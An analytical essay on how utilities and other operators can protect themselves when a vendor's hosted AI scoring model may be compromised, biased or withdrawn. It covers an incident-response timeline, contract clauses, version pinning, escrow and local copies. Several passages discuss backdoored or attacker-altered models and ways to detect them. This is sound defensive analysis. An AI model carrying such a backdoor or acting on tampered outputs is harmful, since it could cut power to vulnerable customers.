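Suppose the distributor disconnects the ten feeders with the lowest scores at 17:45 on a winter evening. At 18:00, the vendor phones to say that an intruder has been in its systems for a week and that it does not know whether the scoring model is still sound. How soon the vendor has to call depends on the contract. The distributor has a dispatcher and a security engineer on duty.

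| Time | Dispatcher | Security engineer |
|---|---|---|
| 18:00–18:05 | Stops the switching software from using the scores and clears any switching already scheduled from them | Calls the vendor back on a number the distributor already had |
| 18:05–18:25 | Moves the power cuts to the rotation list, restoring feeders with medical equipment first | Blocks the link to the vendor, closes its maintenance account and revokes its keys |
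| 18:25–18:45 | Checks that the outage map and customer messages no longer use the scores | Copies the logs and recent scores to storage that the vendor cannot reach |
| 18:45–19:00 | Calls in the extra staff that the rotation list requires | Asks what the intruder could reach, and alerts the authorities and other distributors |

The dispatcher finishes switching at 18:25, 40 minutes after the first cuts, so any breathing machines on those lines still have 20 minutes of battery. As she works through the rotation list, she also has to skip feeders with medical equipment, or she will put people on another street in the same danger.

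The order of the first two steps matters because, if the engineer cut the vendor's link while the switching software was still using the scores, the software might carry on with the last ones it had received. Salesloft's main product similarly kept working from the last synchronised data when Salesforce disconnected it as a precaution. That is convenient for sales records, but the distributor's last scores may be the ones that the intruder altered.

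The call could also be a trick to make the distributor turn off a system that is working properly. The engineer calls back to check, but the dispatcher does not wait for the answer. Suppose that, compared with good scores, using the rotation list for an evening does $100,000 more harm, and scores altered to hit the most vulnerable customers could do $5 million more. Dropping the scores is then worthwhile if there is more than a 2% chance that the intruder altered them. Many intruders only steal data, as the one at Salesloft apparently did, so the true chance may be low, but at 18:00 nobody can be confident that it is below 2%. On an evening without a shortage, dropping the scores does almost no harm.

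By 19:00 the distributor has protected its grid, but it still can't tell whether the hosted model is safe. Its 50 stored cases might reveal a crude change but not a backdoor. If the vendor offers a repaired version that evening, the distributor should refuse it until the vendor has secured the update channel and can show that the new version comes from a copy made before the break-in. The distributor can then compare the new version's scores with its own records for a few days before letting them affect a switch. It has 30 days of fallback, so it doesn't have to accept the vendor's first assurance.

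## Contract terms that give the operator power to act

When the vendor phoned the distributor at 18:00, the intruder had already been in its systems for a week. The contract largely determines how soon the vendor must make such a call, whether the distributor may refuse the repaired version, and who pays for the extra dispatchers. The distributor has the most influence over these terms before signing, when it can still buy from someone else.

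### What official guidance tells operators to demand

In their December 2025 guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to press vendors of operational technology (OT) on six points:

- explicit details of the AI features in each product
- a list of the product's software components, with the origin of its models and where they run
- a warning if the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
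- a policy on where the operator's data go and whether the vendor may train on them
- whether the product can run on site or without constant access to the vendor's cloud
- the conditions for turning AI features off and on, with the operator in control

The requirement to warn customers about improper advice covers more than an ordinary security policy, which applies only to vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. If the vendor learned from a storm at another distributor that its model classifies houses as empty when their meters stop reporting, this term would require it to tell its other customers, which a security policy would not.

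The list doesn't include advance notice of new versions, deadlines for repairs or help with leaving a vendor. The law firm Pillsbury expects future contracts to cover notice of changes that could affect risk, but notes that the guidance leaves open how operators should evaluate vendors and allocate liability. The guidance is also voluntary, so a vendor can refuse the terms.

### Two model contracts

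Public buyers have drafted fuller terms. A public body can attach the European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) to its main contract as a schedule. The clauses are non-binding, as Inside Privacy's *EU’s Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* notes, and a light version covers systems that are not high-risk.

The White House budget office's memorandum M-25-22 (April 2025) tells US federal agencies to protect themselves against vendor lock-in when they buy AI. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has since written a contract clause that reflects the same policy, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). GSA issued the clause on 28 September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October.

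The final GSA clause covers only large language models. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to contracts for AI capabilities of any kind, including the predictive models that infrastructure operators mostly use. The final clause would not apply to the distributor's scoring model even if a federal agency bought it, but an operator can still borrow the clause's wording.

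| Subject | EU model clauses, high-risk version | GSA clause, final version |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping the system | Vendor must build in ways to override outputs and a "stop" button | Buyer may suspend use at any time |
| New versions | Updated documents with every substantial modification | 30 days' notice of a material change |
| Incidents | Vendor must have a procedure for reporting serious ones | Notice within 72 hours, then daily updates |
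| Checks by the buyer | Yearly audit, and another after a substantial modification | Automated assessments of the model |
| Tuned models | Rights cover data, not weights | Buyer owns custom developments, which the vendor normally deletes at the end |
| Leaving | Handover of data and logs | Export in open or standard formats |

Sanchez-Graells objects in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the EU model clauses, by design, contain no substantive limits on how anyone develops or uses AI. He seems to be writing about an earlier version, but much of the objection still applies. The 2025 text requires an appropriate level of accuracy but leaves the buyer to describe that level in a blank annex. A city with its own data scientists can do this, but a small waterworks might copy the description from the vendor's brochure.

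### The right to disable or override

The EU clauses require the vendor to design the system so that the buyer's staff can "disregard, override or reverse the output" and stop the system in a safe state. The GSA clause lets the government "suspend use of the LLM at any time", according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* adds that the vendor must provide "commercially reasonable means" for human oversight and intervention.

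The EU wording is more useful for embedded AI because it requires the vendor to build in a safe state. A right to suspend use does little for a waterworks whose pump stops when the model does. The waterworks should define "safe state" in the contract, for example as the pump running at a fixed speed and obeying local commands. Otherwise, the maker of the pump controller could argue that a stopped pump is safe because it can't flood anything, even if the town runs out of water.

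The distributor can already ignore its feeder scores, so its problem is more likely to be paying for them while they are suspended. If the scores cost $150,000 a year, it would pay $25,000 during a two-month suspension. The contract should stop the fees while the system is off because of a fault, or managers will hesitate to turn it off. It should also confirm that disabling the AI doesn't void the warranty on the rest of the product.

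### Version pinning and notice of changes

Version pinning means keeping one version of a model in use until the operator agrees to a change. Neither set of clauses seems to give the buyer a full right to this. The EU clauses count any new versions as part of the AI system and require the vendor to update the documentation after a substantial modification, but they don't let the buyer refuse the modification.

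GSA relies on notice from the vendor. Legal 500 reports that the vendor must give 30 days' written notice before a material change, such as replacing one language model with another. If a developer retires a model, the vendor must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor.

Thirty days' notice is too short for the distributor. It needs 80 days to test a successor and can run its fallback for 30, so it would have neither a tested successor nor a fallback for 80 − 30 − 30 = 20 days. It should ask for at least 50 days' notice. A hospital that can test a new version in two weeks needs much less, so an operator should calculate its own notice period rather than copy one from another contract.

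The five-day rule reduces how much notice is lost along the supply chain. In the earlier example, the developer gave 60 days' notice and the vendor let 20 pass before telling anyone. If the vendor passed the notice on in five business days, or about a week, the distributor would get 53 days instead of 40. If the distributor had to replace the whole product, its exposed time would fall from 200 days to 187. The developer's own notice period still matters more to the distributor.

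GSA's rule for declining quality is weaker. According to FedScoop, the vendor must report a material change that increases bias, weakens safety limits or degrades performance "within seven calendar days", which seems to allow notice after the change. Suppose a new version of a hospital's sepsis model gives patients lower scores, so that two patients a day who should trigger the alarm no longer do. Even if the vendor noticed at once, fourteen patients could go without an alarm before it had to tell anyone. The hospital's own daily test on stored cases would reveal the problem sooner.

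The first draft of the GSA clause, from March 2026, would have given the government access to the old and new models at the same time, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). An operator should ask for the same access even if it gets no right to pin a version, because it can then run both models on the same live records and compare the results before relying on the new one.

A pinning clause can fail if it defines "version" too narrowly. CrowdStrike's setting for staying on older versions failed in this way in July 2024. For an AI product, the definition should cover filters, instructions and reference data as well as weights. The operator can test whether the version has stayed the same by rerunning stored cases and comparing the results with earlier ones.

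Vendors can reasonably object to pinning because if 50 customers each pin a different version, the vendor has to host and secure all 50. An end date for each pin, such as 12 months after a successor appears, limits how long the vendor must support old versions. Urgent security fixes also need an exception, but a vendor might label an ordinary update as a security fix. The contract could allow the exception only if the vendor identifies the vulnerability and changes nothing else.

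### Repair times for bias and security faults

A supplier that has reason to think its system breaches the EU clauses must "immediately take the necessary corrective actions", but it can argue that it began immediately and that retraining takes time. The duty also applies only to breaches of the clauses. For example, a hospital whose contract specified accurate cost predictions could not have complained about the biased score that Obermeyer's team audited, because the score predicted costs accurately.

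The operator therefore has to write the measure of bias that matters to it into the contract. The distributor's contract could require that, on a yearly sample of feeders, the average error for poorly metered districts stay within 3 points of the average for other districts. The 12-point gap in the earlier example would then be a breach. The general EU requirements to look for bias and use representative data help, but it is much easier to dispute whether a vendor has met them than whether it has met a numerical limit.

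Security faults and biases also need separate deadlines. After a break-in, the vendor should cut off the intruder within hours, and a clean version can follow when it is ready. A biased model needs new data and careful testing, so a deadline of a few days would encourage the vendor to rush. A better contract would give the vendor a few days to offer a workaround, such as a documented correction for the affected group, and perhaps 60 days to repair the model.

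A deadline also needs a penalty large enough to change the vendor's decision. In the storm example, the vendor waited because the repair cost $200,000 and waiting cost it only $100,000. The contract would have to add a penalty of more than $100,000 to make the repair worthwhile. Many contracts limit such penalties to a small part of the fee. If the limit were 10% of the $150,000 fee, the distributor would get a credit of at most $15,000, and the vendor would still save money by waiting.

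A right to terminate may be stronger. If the contract has three years left, the vendor would lose $450,000 in revenue, though less in profit. But the threat is credible only if the distributor can leave. A vendor that knows the distributor needs 270 days to replace the product will not take a threat to terminate next month very seriously.

Even the US government has limited what it can recover from a vendor. FedScoop reports that GSA capped a vendor's liability for decommissioning costs at 25% of the affected order after a termination for cause. The same cap on the distributor's annual order would be $37,500, a small part of the cost of a replacement.

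### Incident notice

Under the GSA clause, a vendor that discovers an incident that may affect government data must report it within 72 hours. Legal 500 adds that the vendor must then preserve evidence for 90 days and send daily updates until it resolves the incident.

Three days may be an acceptable deadline for reporting stolen data, but it's far too long for a model whose scores can lead to someone's power being cut off. If the vendor finds the intruder at 18:00 on Monday, it could wait until 18:00 on Thursday to report it, and the distributor might use altered scores on the three evenings in between. An operator whose equipment acts on a model's output should ask for a phone call to its control room within an hour of a serious suspicion, because an email sent to the purchasing department in the evening is unlikely to be read in time.

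Vendors may resist giving these early warnings because a false one looks bad and a true one looks like an admission of fault. The contract can state that an early warning isn't an admission of liability. An early deadline will lead to more false warnings, but the distributor can tolerate them because ignoring the scores on an evening without a shortage does almost no harm. False warnings would be a bigger problem for a hospital that relies on sepsis alarms around the clock.

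### Tests and audits

The EU clauses entitle the buyer to an audit once a year and after any substantial modification. The vendor must make its staff available for interviews and let the auditor into its premises. The buyer can publish the conclusions and set a reasonable deadline for repairing defects. The buyer pays for the auditor and compensates the vendor for its costs, but owes the vendor nothing if the audit finds that the vendor failed to meet its obligations.

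An audit that costs $100,000 makes little sense for a distributor that pays $150,000 a year for the product. If 50 customers split the cost, each would pay $2,000. CISA and its partners also accept proof that the vendor has commissioned its own security audits. That is cheaper still for the distributor, but the vendor chooses the auditor and the questions, and the audit is unlikely to cover the distributor's unusual meters.

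Permission to run tests is more useful day to day. GSA reserves a right to "conduct automated assessments of the LLM" for bias, truthfulness and safety, among other things. An operator of a hosted model needs at least the right to run its stored test cases every day, keep the results, and try deliberately misleading inputs without the vendor treating this as misuse. Otherwise the vendor might suspend the operator's account for checking that the model still works.

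The EU clauses also require the vendor, if the buyer asks, to test the system in the buyer's own environment before delivery. That is the best time to find faults such as a product reading a missing value as zero.

### Rights in data and tuned models

Under the EU clauses, the buyer's rights in its data extend to labelled, cleaned or enriched versions. If the distributor adopted this wording, it would own the dispatchers' corrections of bad scores and could give them to the next vendor. The vendor must hand over the data in a common file format and may use it only for the contract, unless an annex provides otherwise.

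The clauses also give the buyer the vendor's own training data on request, again subject to the annex. The scoring model's vendor would certainly use the annex to exclude other utilities' records, and those utilities would want it to.

Neither of these rights covers the tuned weights. The GSA clause is better here because the government owns "Custom Developments", meaning configurations or enhancements made specifically for it, while the vendor keeps the underlying model. But according to Legal 500, the vendor must delete custom developments at the end of the contract, including fine-tuned weights, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. If an operator copied this clause and didn't give that written direction, the vendor would have to delete the weights the operator had paid to tune over several winters. The contract should require the vendor to deliver a working copy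 before deleting them.

The operator may still be unable to run that copy. Tuning often produces a small file that works only with the vendor's base model, and owning that file doesn't give the operator a licence for the base model. The corrected data are usually safer to take than the tuned file.

### Permission to modify without losing support

An operator allowed to alter the product needs protection against the vendor blaming every later fault on the alteration. The optional part of the EU clauses lets the buyer or a third party use the vendor's data sets to develop the system further, but does not specify who supports the modified system.

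The distributor could ask for a contract that lists the changes the distributor may make, such as adjusting the weight of medical need or retraining on its own storm records within set limits. It could also ask the vendor to keep supporting every part that the distributor has not changed. If the two disagree about what caused a fault, the contract should require the vendor to run the same inputs through the original version. If the original ranks feeders just as badly in a heatwave, the distributor's change did not cause the fault.

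The list of permitted changes can also keep the operator from becoming the legal provider under the EU's AI Act, if the vendor's original assessment covers those changes. The EU clauses already require the technical documentation to describe any "pre-determined changes", so the parties could include local retraining in that description. The vendor then has to test the permitted range beforehand and will charge for the testing, which is probably worthwhile only if several customers want the same changes.

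### Duties for the model developer

The vendor makes most of these promises, but many vendors depend on another company's model. The EU clauses require the vendor to describe the outside models it used and the contracts that cover them. This at least lets the buyer see which promises the vendor can't keep by itself.

GSA has also tried to bind the developer through flow-down terms, which the vendor must put into its own contracts with suppliers. According to Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026), the June 2026 draft covered developers, operators, integrators and service providers that may not be party to the main contract. PSC (2026), an association of US government contractors, called these duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose weights are published for anyone to use. A vendor can download such a model without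 contacting its developer, so there may be no supplier to sign the terms.

The final clause applies the duties only to subcontractors that handle government data. Nvidia had argued for this limit, saying that obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship", according to FedScoop. The compromise works fairly well for an infrastructure operator. A developer that hosts the model has duties because it receives the operator's data. A developer that only published the weights has none, but the vendor has its own copy and can keep an old version running without the developer's help. The weakness is that the vendor may not have the skill to repair a fault inside the published model.

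Further up the supply chain, Article 25 of the EU AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Many open-source components are exempt. The requirement takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules, which is December 2027 for most infrastructure systems.

A vendor may also agree to a flow-down term that it cannot keep. A vendor that spends $50,000 a year on a large developer's model has little chance of changing that developer's standard terms. If it promises the distributor 12 months of version pinning anyway and the developer retires the model after six, the distributor is left with a claim for damages against a small company. The distributor would do better to read the developer's terms before signing and to ask the vendor to keep a second model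 tested and ready.

### Exit help and termination

GSA requires vendors to support the export of government data in open or standard formats, provide suitable interfaces, and avoid restrictions that materially hinder a move to another service. Legal 500 advises vendors to arrange this before the contract starts, because doing so at the end can be costly or technically impracticable. The same advice applies to the customer. The distributor could ask for a trial export every year and check that another program can read the file.

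The distributor also needs a clause that obliges the vendor to continue the service for a fixed time after either side gives notice, because exporting the data doesn't keep the service running during a move. If replacing the product takes 270 days and the fallback lasts 30, then 240 days of continued service would reduce the distributor's exposed time to zero. The clause should also fix the price for that period, since the vendor could otherwise charge what it likes while the distributor is unable to switch.

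An exit clause doesn't help if the vendor can't carry it out. A bankrupt company may have nobody left to run the servers, and a company under a government order has to obey it, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Standard terms that excuse the vendor in such cases are mostly reasonable, but the operator should limit the excuse to what the order requires, so that the vendor still has to hand over the data. One protection against bankruptcy is escrow, in which the vendor deposits its software or model weights with a neutral party.

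Many standard terms let a vendor suspend a customer for a late payment or suspected misuse. A water company should ask for a warning and time to correct the problem before any suspension, except where the law forbids the vendor to continue. According to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), vendors gained similar protection in the June draft, which required the government to give written notice and a chance to remedy the breach before terminating for cause.

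### Terms that the law imposes

Small operators are better off if the law requires the term, because the vendor then has to offer it to every customer of that kind.

Europe's banks have the strongest contractual rights of this kind. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets out what banks, insurers and other financial firms must include in their contracts with technology suppliers. The supplier must help during an incident at no extra cost or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also include numerical performance targets, notice of developments that could affect the service, rights of access and audit, and a transition period during which the supplier continues to provide the service. EU authorities directly oversee the suppliers they designate as critical.

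Although DORA doesn't cover power or water companies, it shows that large technology suppliers can accept such terms. A European utility could ask a vendor that also sells to banks for the terms the banks already get. DORA sets no general deadline for correcting a model and gives customers no right to stay on a particular version, so the utility would still have to negotiate both.

The EU Data Act applies to more customers but addresses fewer problems. Since September 2025, it has given customers of cloud and similar services a right to switch. The contract cannot require more than two months' notice, and the provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days while keeping the service running. If 30 days isn't technically feasible, the provider can take up to seven months. The customer can extend the transition once, for as long as it considers appropriate. From 12 January 2027,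 providers may no longer charge for switching.

A distributor in the EU could therefore give notice and extend the transition to cover its 270 days, if its scoring service counts as a data processing service under the Act. But this right helps only when the customer decides to leave, because the Act doesn't oblige a vendor that ends the service to continue it for 270 days. The export rules also exclude material protected by the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets, and a vendor would presumably argue that this exclusion covers tuned weights.

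In the United States, the electricity industry's reliability body, NERC, writes and enforces a standard on supply-chain risk called CIP-013. It requires owners and operators of the more important parts of the high-voltage grid to have a plan for buying equipment and software. The plan must cover how vendors will tell them about security incidents, known vulnerabilities, and vendor employees who should no longer have access. It must also cover coordinating the response to incidents, checking that software is genuine, and controlling vendors' remote access.

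CIP-013 binds the utility, not the vendor. The requirement that a utility carry out its plan does not cover the actual terms of the contract or whether the vendor keeps to them. A utility can therefore comply by asking for incident notice and recording that the vendor refused. The standard also covers only security, so it does not address a biased model, and it excludes most local distribution equipment. Still, a utility's buyers can cite it when a vendor asks why they want these terms.

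### Bargaining power

Few signed contracts between utilities and AI vendors are public, so it is hard to know how often operators get terms like these. IAPP's opinion article *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* claims that the EU clauses are rapidly becoming a reliable source of best practice for private contracts. Lawyers may be consulting the clauses, but that doesn't show how often vendors agree to them.

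The three versions of the GSA clause are better evidence because they show what happened when one of the world's largest buyers made demands and vendors responded publicly. The June draft alone drew over 75 comments, according to FedScoop. One was *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members account for a significant share of sales through GSA contracts.

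The government made large concessions between March and September. The March draft would have banned foreign AI components and barred vendors from refusing requests based on their own discretionary policies. The June draft dropped a licence to use the vendor's system for any lawful government purpose, added a cap on liability, and replaced the foreign ban with a preference for American systems. The final clause narrowed the flow-down duties and reduced detailed rules on bias to a duty of "reasonable efforts".

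However, the government kept its right to stop using the AI. The June version let it suspend use only until the vendor had dealt with performance problems, and the final clause removed that limit. The government also kept ownership of its data, the right to be notified of changes and incidents, and the rule that the clause overrides the vendor's commercial terms. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) predicts that vendors will keep disputing that rule.

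This suggests that vendors will grant customers the right to stop the AI, monitor it and leave more readily than they will accept duties that affect their models or increase their liability. This is only one case, and GSA could impose its final text, which a small utility can't. But a small utility might sensibly focus on the same terms, because the vendor gives up little by accepting them and they are the ones an operator with a working fallback needs most.

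The rule about the vendor's commercial terms is also worth copying. Many vendors publish their terms online and reserve the right to change them. If the distributor negotiates 50 days' notice and an employee later clicks "accept" on new terms that require no notice, the vendor may claim that the new terms apply. One sentence giving the signed contract priority over online terms should prevent this.

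Operators can also buy together. If 50 distributors each pay $150,000 a year, together they are a customer worth $7.5 million a year, and the vendor has to negotiate only once. FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use* reports that in August 2025 GSA added the three companies' products to a purchasing schedule that state and local governments can also use at a lower price. A city-owned waterworks could buy through this schedule, but it should check that it gets the contractual rights as well as the price. The GovAI Coalition, a group of mostly local US public agencies that the city of San José started, publishes a template vendor agreement and a fact sheet for vendors to fill in, so a small town doesn't have to write its own.

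Joint buying is risky because all 50 distributors may end up with the same model and the same fault at the same time. The group should negotiate the terms together but let each member disable the system, refuse a version or leave on its own, because a dispatcher can't wait for the group to vote.

### The distributor at 2 a.m.

Suppose the distributor's contract gives it almost everything it wanted: 50 days' notice of new versions, the right to refuse them, a four-hour deadline for urgent repairs and a yearly audit. At midnight in January, the vendor installs a new version by mistake. At 2 a.m. a power station fails, and the dispatcher has to disconnect ten feeders. She notices that nine of the ten lowest scores belong to poorly metered districts.

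| Term | What it does for her at 2 a.m. | What would make it work |
|---|---|---|
| Right to disable | Lets her drop the scores | A control path of her own and a current rotation list |
| Version pinning | Gives the distributor a claim against the vendor, while the new version keeps running | Software at the distributor that rejects scores from an unapproved version |
| Return to the old version | Nothing until someone at the vendor acts | An old version that stays online, with a switch she can use |
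| Four-hour repair | A correct model at about 6 a.m. if she reports the fault immediately | A fallback that lasts until then |
| Incident notice | Nothing, because the vendor hasn't noticed its mistake | Her own alert when the scores change suddenly |
| Audit, data and exit rights | Nothing | No technical means would help tonight |

The right to disable is the only one she can use by herself, and she would have had most of it without a contract.

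The pinning clause could have protected the dispatcher if the distributor had built a way to enforce it. Before accepting each new list of scores, the distributor's switching software could have sent the vendor 50 stored cases and rejected the list if the answers had changed. It would then have rejected the first list after midnight and alerted her two hours before the power station failed. This check works even if the vendor forgets to change the version number or doesn't know that anything has changed.

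The contract can help get these safeguards built. The distributor could withhold the first payment until two tests have succeeded. In the first, its staff unplug the vendor's link and manage a simulated shortage using the rotation list. In the second, the vendor sends a deliberately altered version, and the switching software rejects it. Both tests should take place on a night shift, with whoever is on duty.

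## Local copies, escrow and emergency access

At 2 a.m., most of the distributor's contract rights depend on someone at the vendor answering the phone. The distributor can act sooner if it already has something it can use without the vendor, such as a copy of the model, an emergency password or a second product that works. Regulators give it a reason to pay for this. *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), guidance from Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, says that a company cannot outsource responsibility for safety, security or fairness, although it may have to rely heavily on what an AI developer tells it. A company is not excused for breaching its licence because AI caused the breach, and Ofgem can impose a penalty of up to 10% of turnover.

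### What an escrow deposit has to contain

An escrow agent releases the vendor's deposit to the customer only after certain events. For the feeder scores, the deposit should hold more than the weights, which are only part of what the customer needs.

| Item | For the feeder scores | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The version in use and earlier approved ones | There is no model to run |
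| Code | The programs that prepare meter data and convert results to the scale of 0 to 100 | The model gets data in a form it cannot use |
| Settings | The weight of medical need, the feeder codes | The scores differ from the ones the distributor tested |
| Test data | 500 stored cases with the scores they should get | Nobody can tell whether the rebuilt system works properly |
| Build instructions | Every step, tool and software version | Engineers lose weeks guessing |
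| Hardware needs | The processor and memory required | The distributor may buy the wrong server |

*What is AI escrow?*, a page from Codekeeper, which sells the service, also lists training data. The distributor's vendor would leave out other utilities' records, so the distributor could run the released model but could hardly retrain it. A vendor that built its product on another company's hosted model has no weights to deposit. Its customers would receive instructions and settings, but would have to get the model from its developer themselves.

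A deposit also creates another copy that could be stolen. *Proof of retention*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, would have developers regularly publish a mathematical proof that they still hold an archived model, without making another copy of it. This could reassure customers that a retired model still exists, but it would not give them a copy to run.

### Trial rebuilds and updates

The best test of a deposit is to build a working system from it. In Escode's *IDG research*, an executive of an escrow business that Escode now owns said the business verified about half of its deposits. He added that developers often accidentally left out critical build instructions and outside tools. He had a commercial interest in saying so because he was selling verification, but the claim is plausible because the vendor's own engineers know the steps by heart.

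Codekeeper's most thorough check has engineers rebuild and run the system in an isolated environment. Escode's *Escrow verification* describes a consultant who works alongside the vendor and records the rebuild. That is weaker evidence if the vendor's staff do the building, because they can fill gaps from memory and may not be available after a bankruptcy. The distributor should therefore ask for a rebuild by strangers:

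1. The agent gives the deposit to an integrator that has never worked on the product, along with an empty server that has no internet connection.
2. The integrator builds the system from the deposited instructions alone.
3. It runs the stored cases and compares the results with the vendor's live scores.
4. It writes down every question it had to ask the vendor, and the vendor adds the answers to the deposit.

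Without an internet connection, the build cannot fetch a missing component from the vendor's servers unnoticed. The distributor also learns from the trial how long a rebuild takes.

The vendor has to keep the deposit current, which software can do automatically. Codekeeper, for example, copies its customers' systems every day. But daily copies would include an attacker's changes, so if an intruder spent a week in the vendor's systems, the last seven deposits may all be compromised. The escrow agent should also keep older versions, perhaps one for each of the past twelve months.

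### When the agent releases the deposit

Most escrow release conditions concern a vendor that has failed or stopped supporting the software. Out-Law (2010), a legal news service, reported that the standard contract of the escrow agent NCC Group allows release if the vendor goes out of business, ceases trading, fails to maintain the software, or transfers its rights to a company that does not take over the escrow duties in time.

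Bias and attacks mostly happen while the vendor is still in business. The only release condition that the 12-point error against poorly metered districts might meet is failure to maintain, and the vendor will reply that it is working on the problem. According to Escode's *Release conditions management*, the vendor gets time to respond to a release request. If it disputes the request, the escrow agent waits for joint instructions or an order from a judge or arbitrator, and does not investigate who is right.

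Suppose an undisputed release takes 30 days and the rebuild 60. The distributor would have its scores back after 90 days, instead of the 270 it needs to replace the product. If the vendor disputes the release and arbitration takes 210 days, the rebuild also finishes after 270 days, and escrow saves no time. Escrow therefore avoids legal delay only if the vendor does not object or no longer exists. This limits one reason an ITWeb article gives for recommending escrow, which is that it avoids delay while lawyers argue during an outage.

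After an attack, a vendor that cannot vouch for its own servers has more reason to agree to an escrow release than a vendor accused of bias, because a deposit from before the break-in may be the quickest way to get its customers working again.

Codekeeper suggests wider release conditions for AI, including sustained performance below an agreed benchmark and the withdrawal of a model version. Vendors have long resisted wider conditions. *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows and Trustee Powers* (2007) explains that they fear customers will use the threat of release as leverage in support disputes, and this fear is justified. The distributor could instead offer a narrow condition, such as two failed bias tests six months apart, both run by a statistician the parties chose beforehand.

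Even then, the released model has the same bias as the hosted one. An engineer can correct a line of code that turns missing readings into zeros, provided the contract allows changes. But if the vendor trained the model to predict the wrong thing, the distributor needs new training data, which escrow will probably not supply.

### How often releases happen

Escrow releases used to be rare. In *Source Code Escrow*, Mezrich (2001) gave their rarity as one reason to doubt that customers needed escrow. NCC said in 2008 that it made no more than about 50 releases a year from 8,000 agreements, or roughly 0.6%. Its releases rose by 150% in 2009, after the financial crisis. Out-Law calculated that this would mean around 125 releases if the earlier figure was 50. Codekeeper's *What to know about software escrow* claims that releases are more common than five years ago but gives no numbers.

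The escrow executive described two cases in which conventional software was released from escrow. A publishing company received a developer's code after the developer ran out of money, and hired some of its engineers to continue the work. A healthcare organisation received the code of an information system after another company bought the developer and stopped supporting the product. Both customers are anonymous, and the account comes from the escrow agent. There seems to be no published case of an infrastructure operator receiving an AI model from escrow and running it.

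IT Brew's *What can IT pros do if an AI vendor disappears?* describes the failure of AllHere Education, the maker of "Ed", a chatbot that Los Angeles schools launched in March 2024. By July, the company had furloughed most of its staff and the chatbot was off. An escrow deposit might have preserved the chatbot, but the district would still have needed people to run it. Similarly, under US bankruptcy law, a customer can keep its rights to the software while the bankrupt vendor's duty to maintain it ends, according to the law firm Finnegan.

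Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's outsourcing policy, *SS2/21*, British banks and insurers should consider escrow among temporary measures that keep a service going after a supplier fails, even if it is not a long-term solution. They should also test their exit plans as far as possible. Singapore's central bank issued guidelines on AI risk on 7 October 2026, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Under these guidelines, a firm that cannot bring the risk of a vendor's AI within acceptable limits should consider limiting, suspending or replacing that AI. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* adds that firms should consider contingency plans before they adopt such a tool. The guidelines take effect in stages from October 2027. Neither regulator's rules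 apply to utilities.

The agent can fail too. In 2024, Escode took over the customers of a rival, World Escrow, after that company became insolvent.

### Copies on the operator's own computers

An operator that already runs the model on its own servers does not have to wait for a release from escrow. Its copy keeps working if the network fails or the vendor withdraws the service, although a government order could make the copy illegal to use.

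The scoring model is small enough for an ordinary server, but a large language model needs much more memory. Its weights often take up two bytes each, so a model with 100 billion weights needs 200 gigabytes of fast memory just to hold them. That requires at least three AI processors with 80 gigabytes each. An operator that can't tolerate a hardware failure has to buy a second set.

The distributor could plausibly pay $80,000 in the first year: $20,000 for two servers, $30,000 in extra licence fees and $30,000 for an engineer one day a week. The vendor will also want protection against theft, such as encrypted weights and a locked server room.

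These protections can undo the benefit of a local copy. Some software won't start without permission from the vendor's server, or stops working when its licence key expires. *OML* (2024) proposes building such control into the model, so that it gives useful results only with a valid cryptographic permission that enforces its owner's policies. If the distributor had to fetch a new permission every day, its local copy would fail a day after the vendor did. A permission should last at least 270 days, the time a replacement takes. The distributor can check this by disconnecting a test server from the network and setting its clock forward by 270 days.

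A local copy can also help detect attacks. A daily check with 50 stored cases will probably miss a backdoor that reacts to one record in 100,000. If the distributor sends every live record to both the hosted model and an older local copy, the two scores will differ on the record that sets off the backdoor. This works only if the distributor made its copy before the attacker got in.

As customers buy electric cars and heat pumps, a local copy trained on older data will rank feeders less and less accurately. The distributor then has to choose between an old version it understands and a new one it must test. Correcting a bias in the local copy requires the same code, data and permission to modify as correcting a copy released from escrow.

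### Open-weight models

An operator can download the weights of an open-weight model immediately and keep them, and many licences also allow it to change them. In 2026 the best open-weight language models still trail the best closed ones on general tests, and most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies.

The gap matters less than it may seem, because an operator only needs a model that is good enough for a particular job. A waterworks that wants summaries of its maintenance logs may not notice the difference. The distributor gains little because nobody publishes a ready-made model of its feeders, so it would have to train one on data it mostly lacks.

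Unlike a bus or an inverter, a downloaded model has no maintenance channel through which its maker could shut it down, and an operator can run it on a server without internet access. But the Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable training of AI models* warns that weights can conceal backdoors, and that an auditor cannot be sure a given set of weights came from the training its developer describes. These risks apply to models whatever their country of origin.

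Most small operators lack the people to make use of the weights, which are even harder to understand than code. When software companies were failing in the recession of 2008 and 2009, an escrow agent quoted by Out-Law warned customers not to end up with "discs full of software code that they cannot understand". He described getting the code as stage one and finding people to look after it as stage two. EscrowTech, another escrow agent, concedes in *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)* that customers may not know how to use what they receive.

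An operator without programmers can still benefit from open weights, because several companies can host the same model. If one host raises its price or closes, the operator can move to another and keep the version it has already tested. The operator has less freedom to move if its vendor adds private tuning that the new host cannot get.

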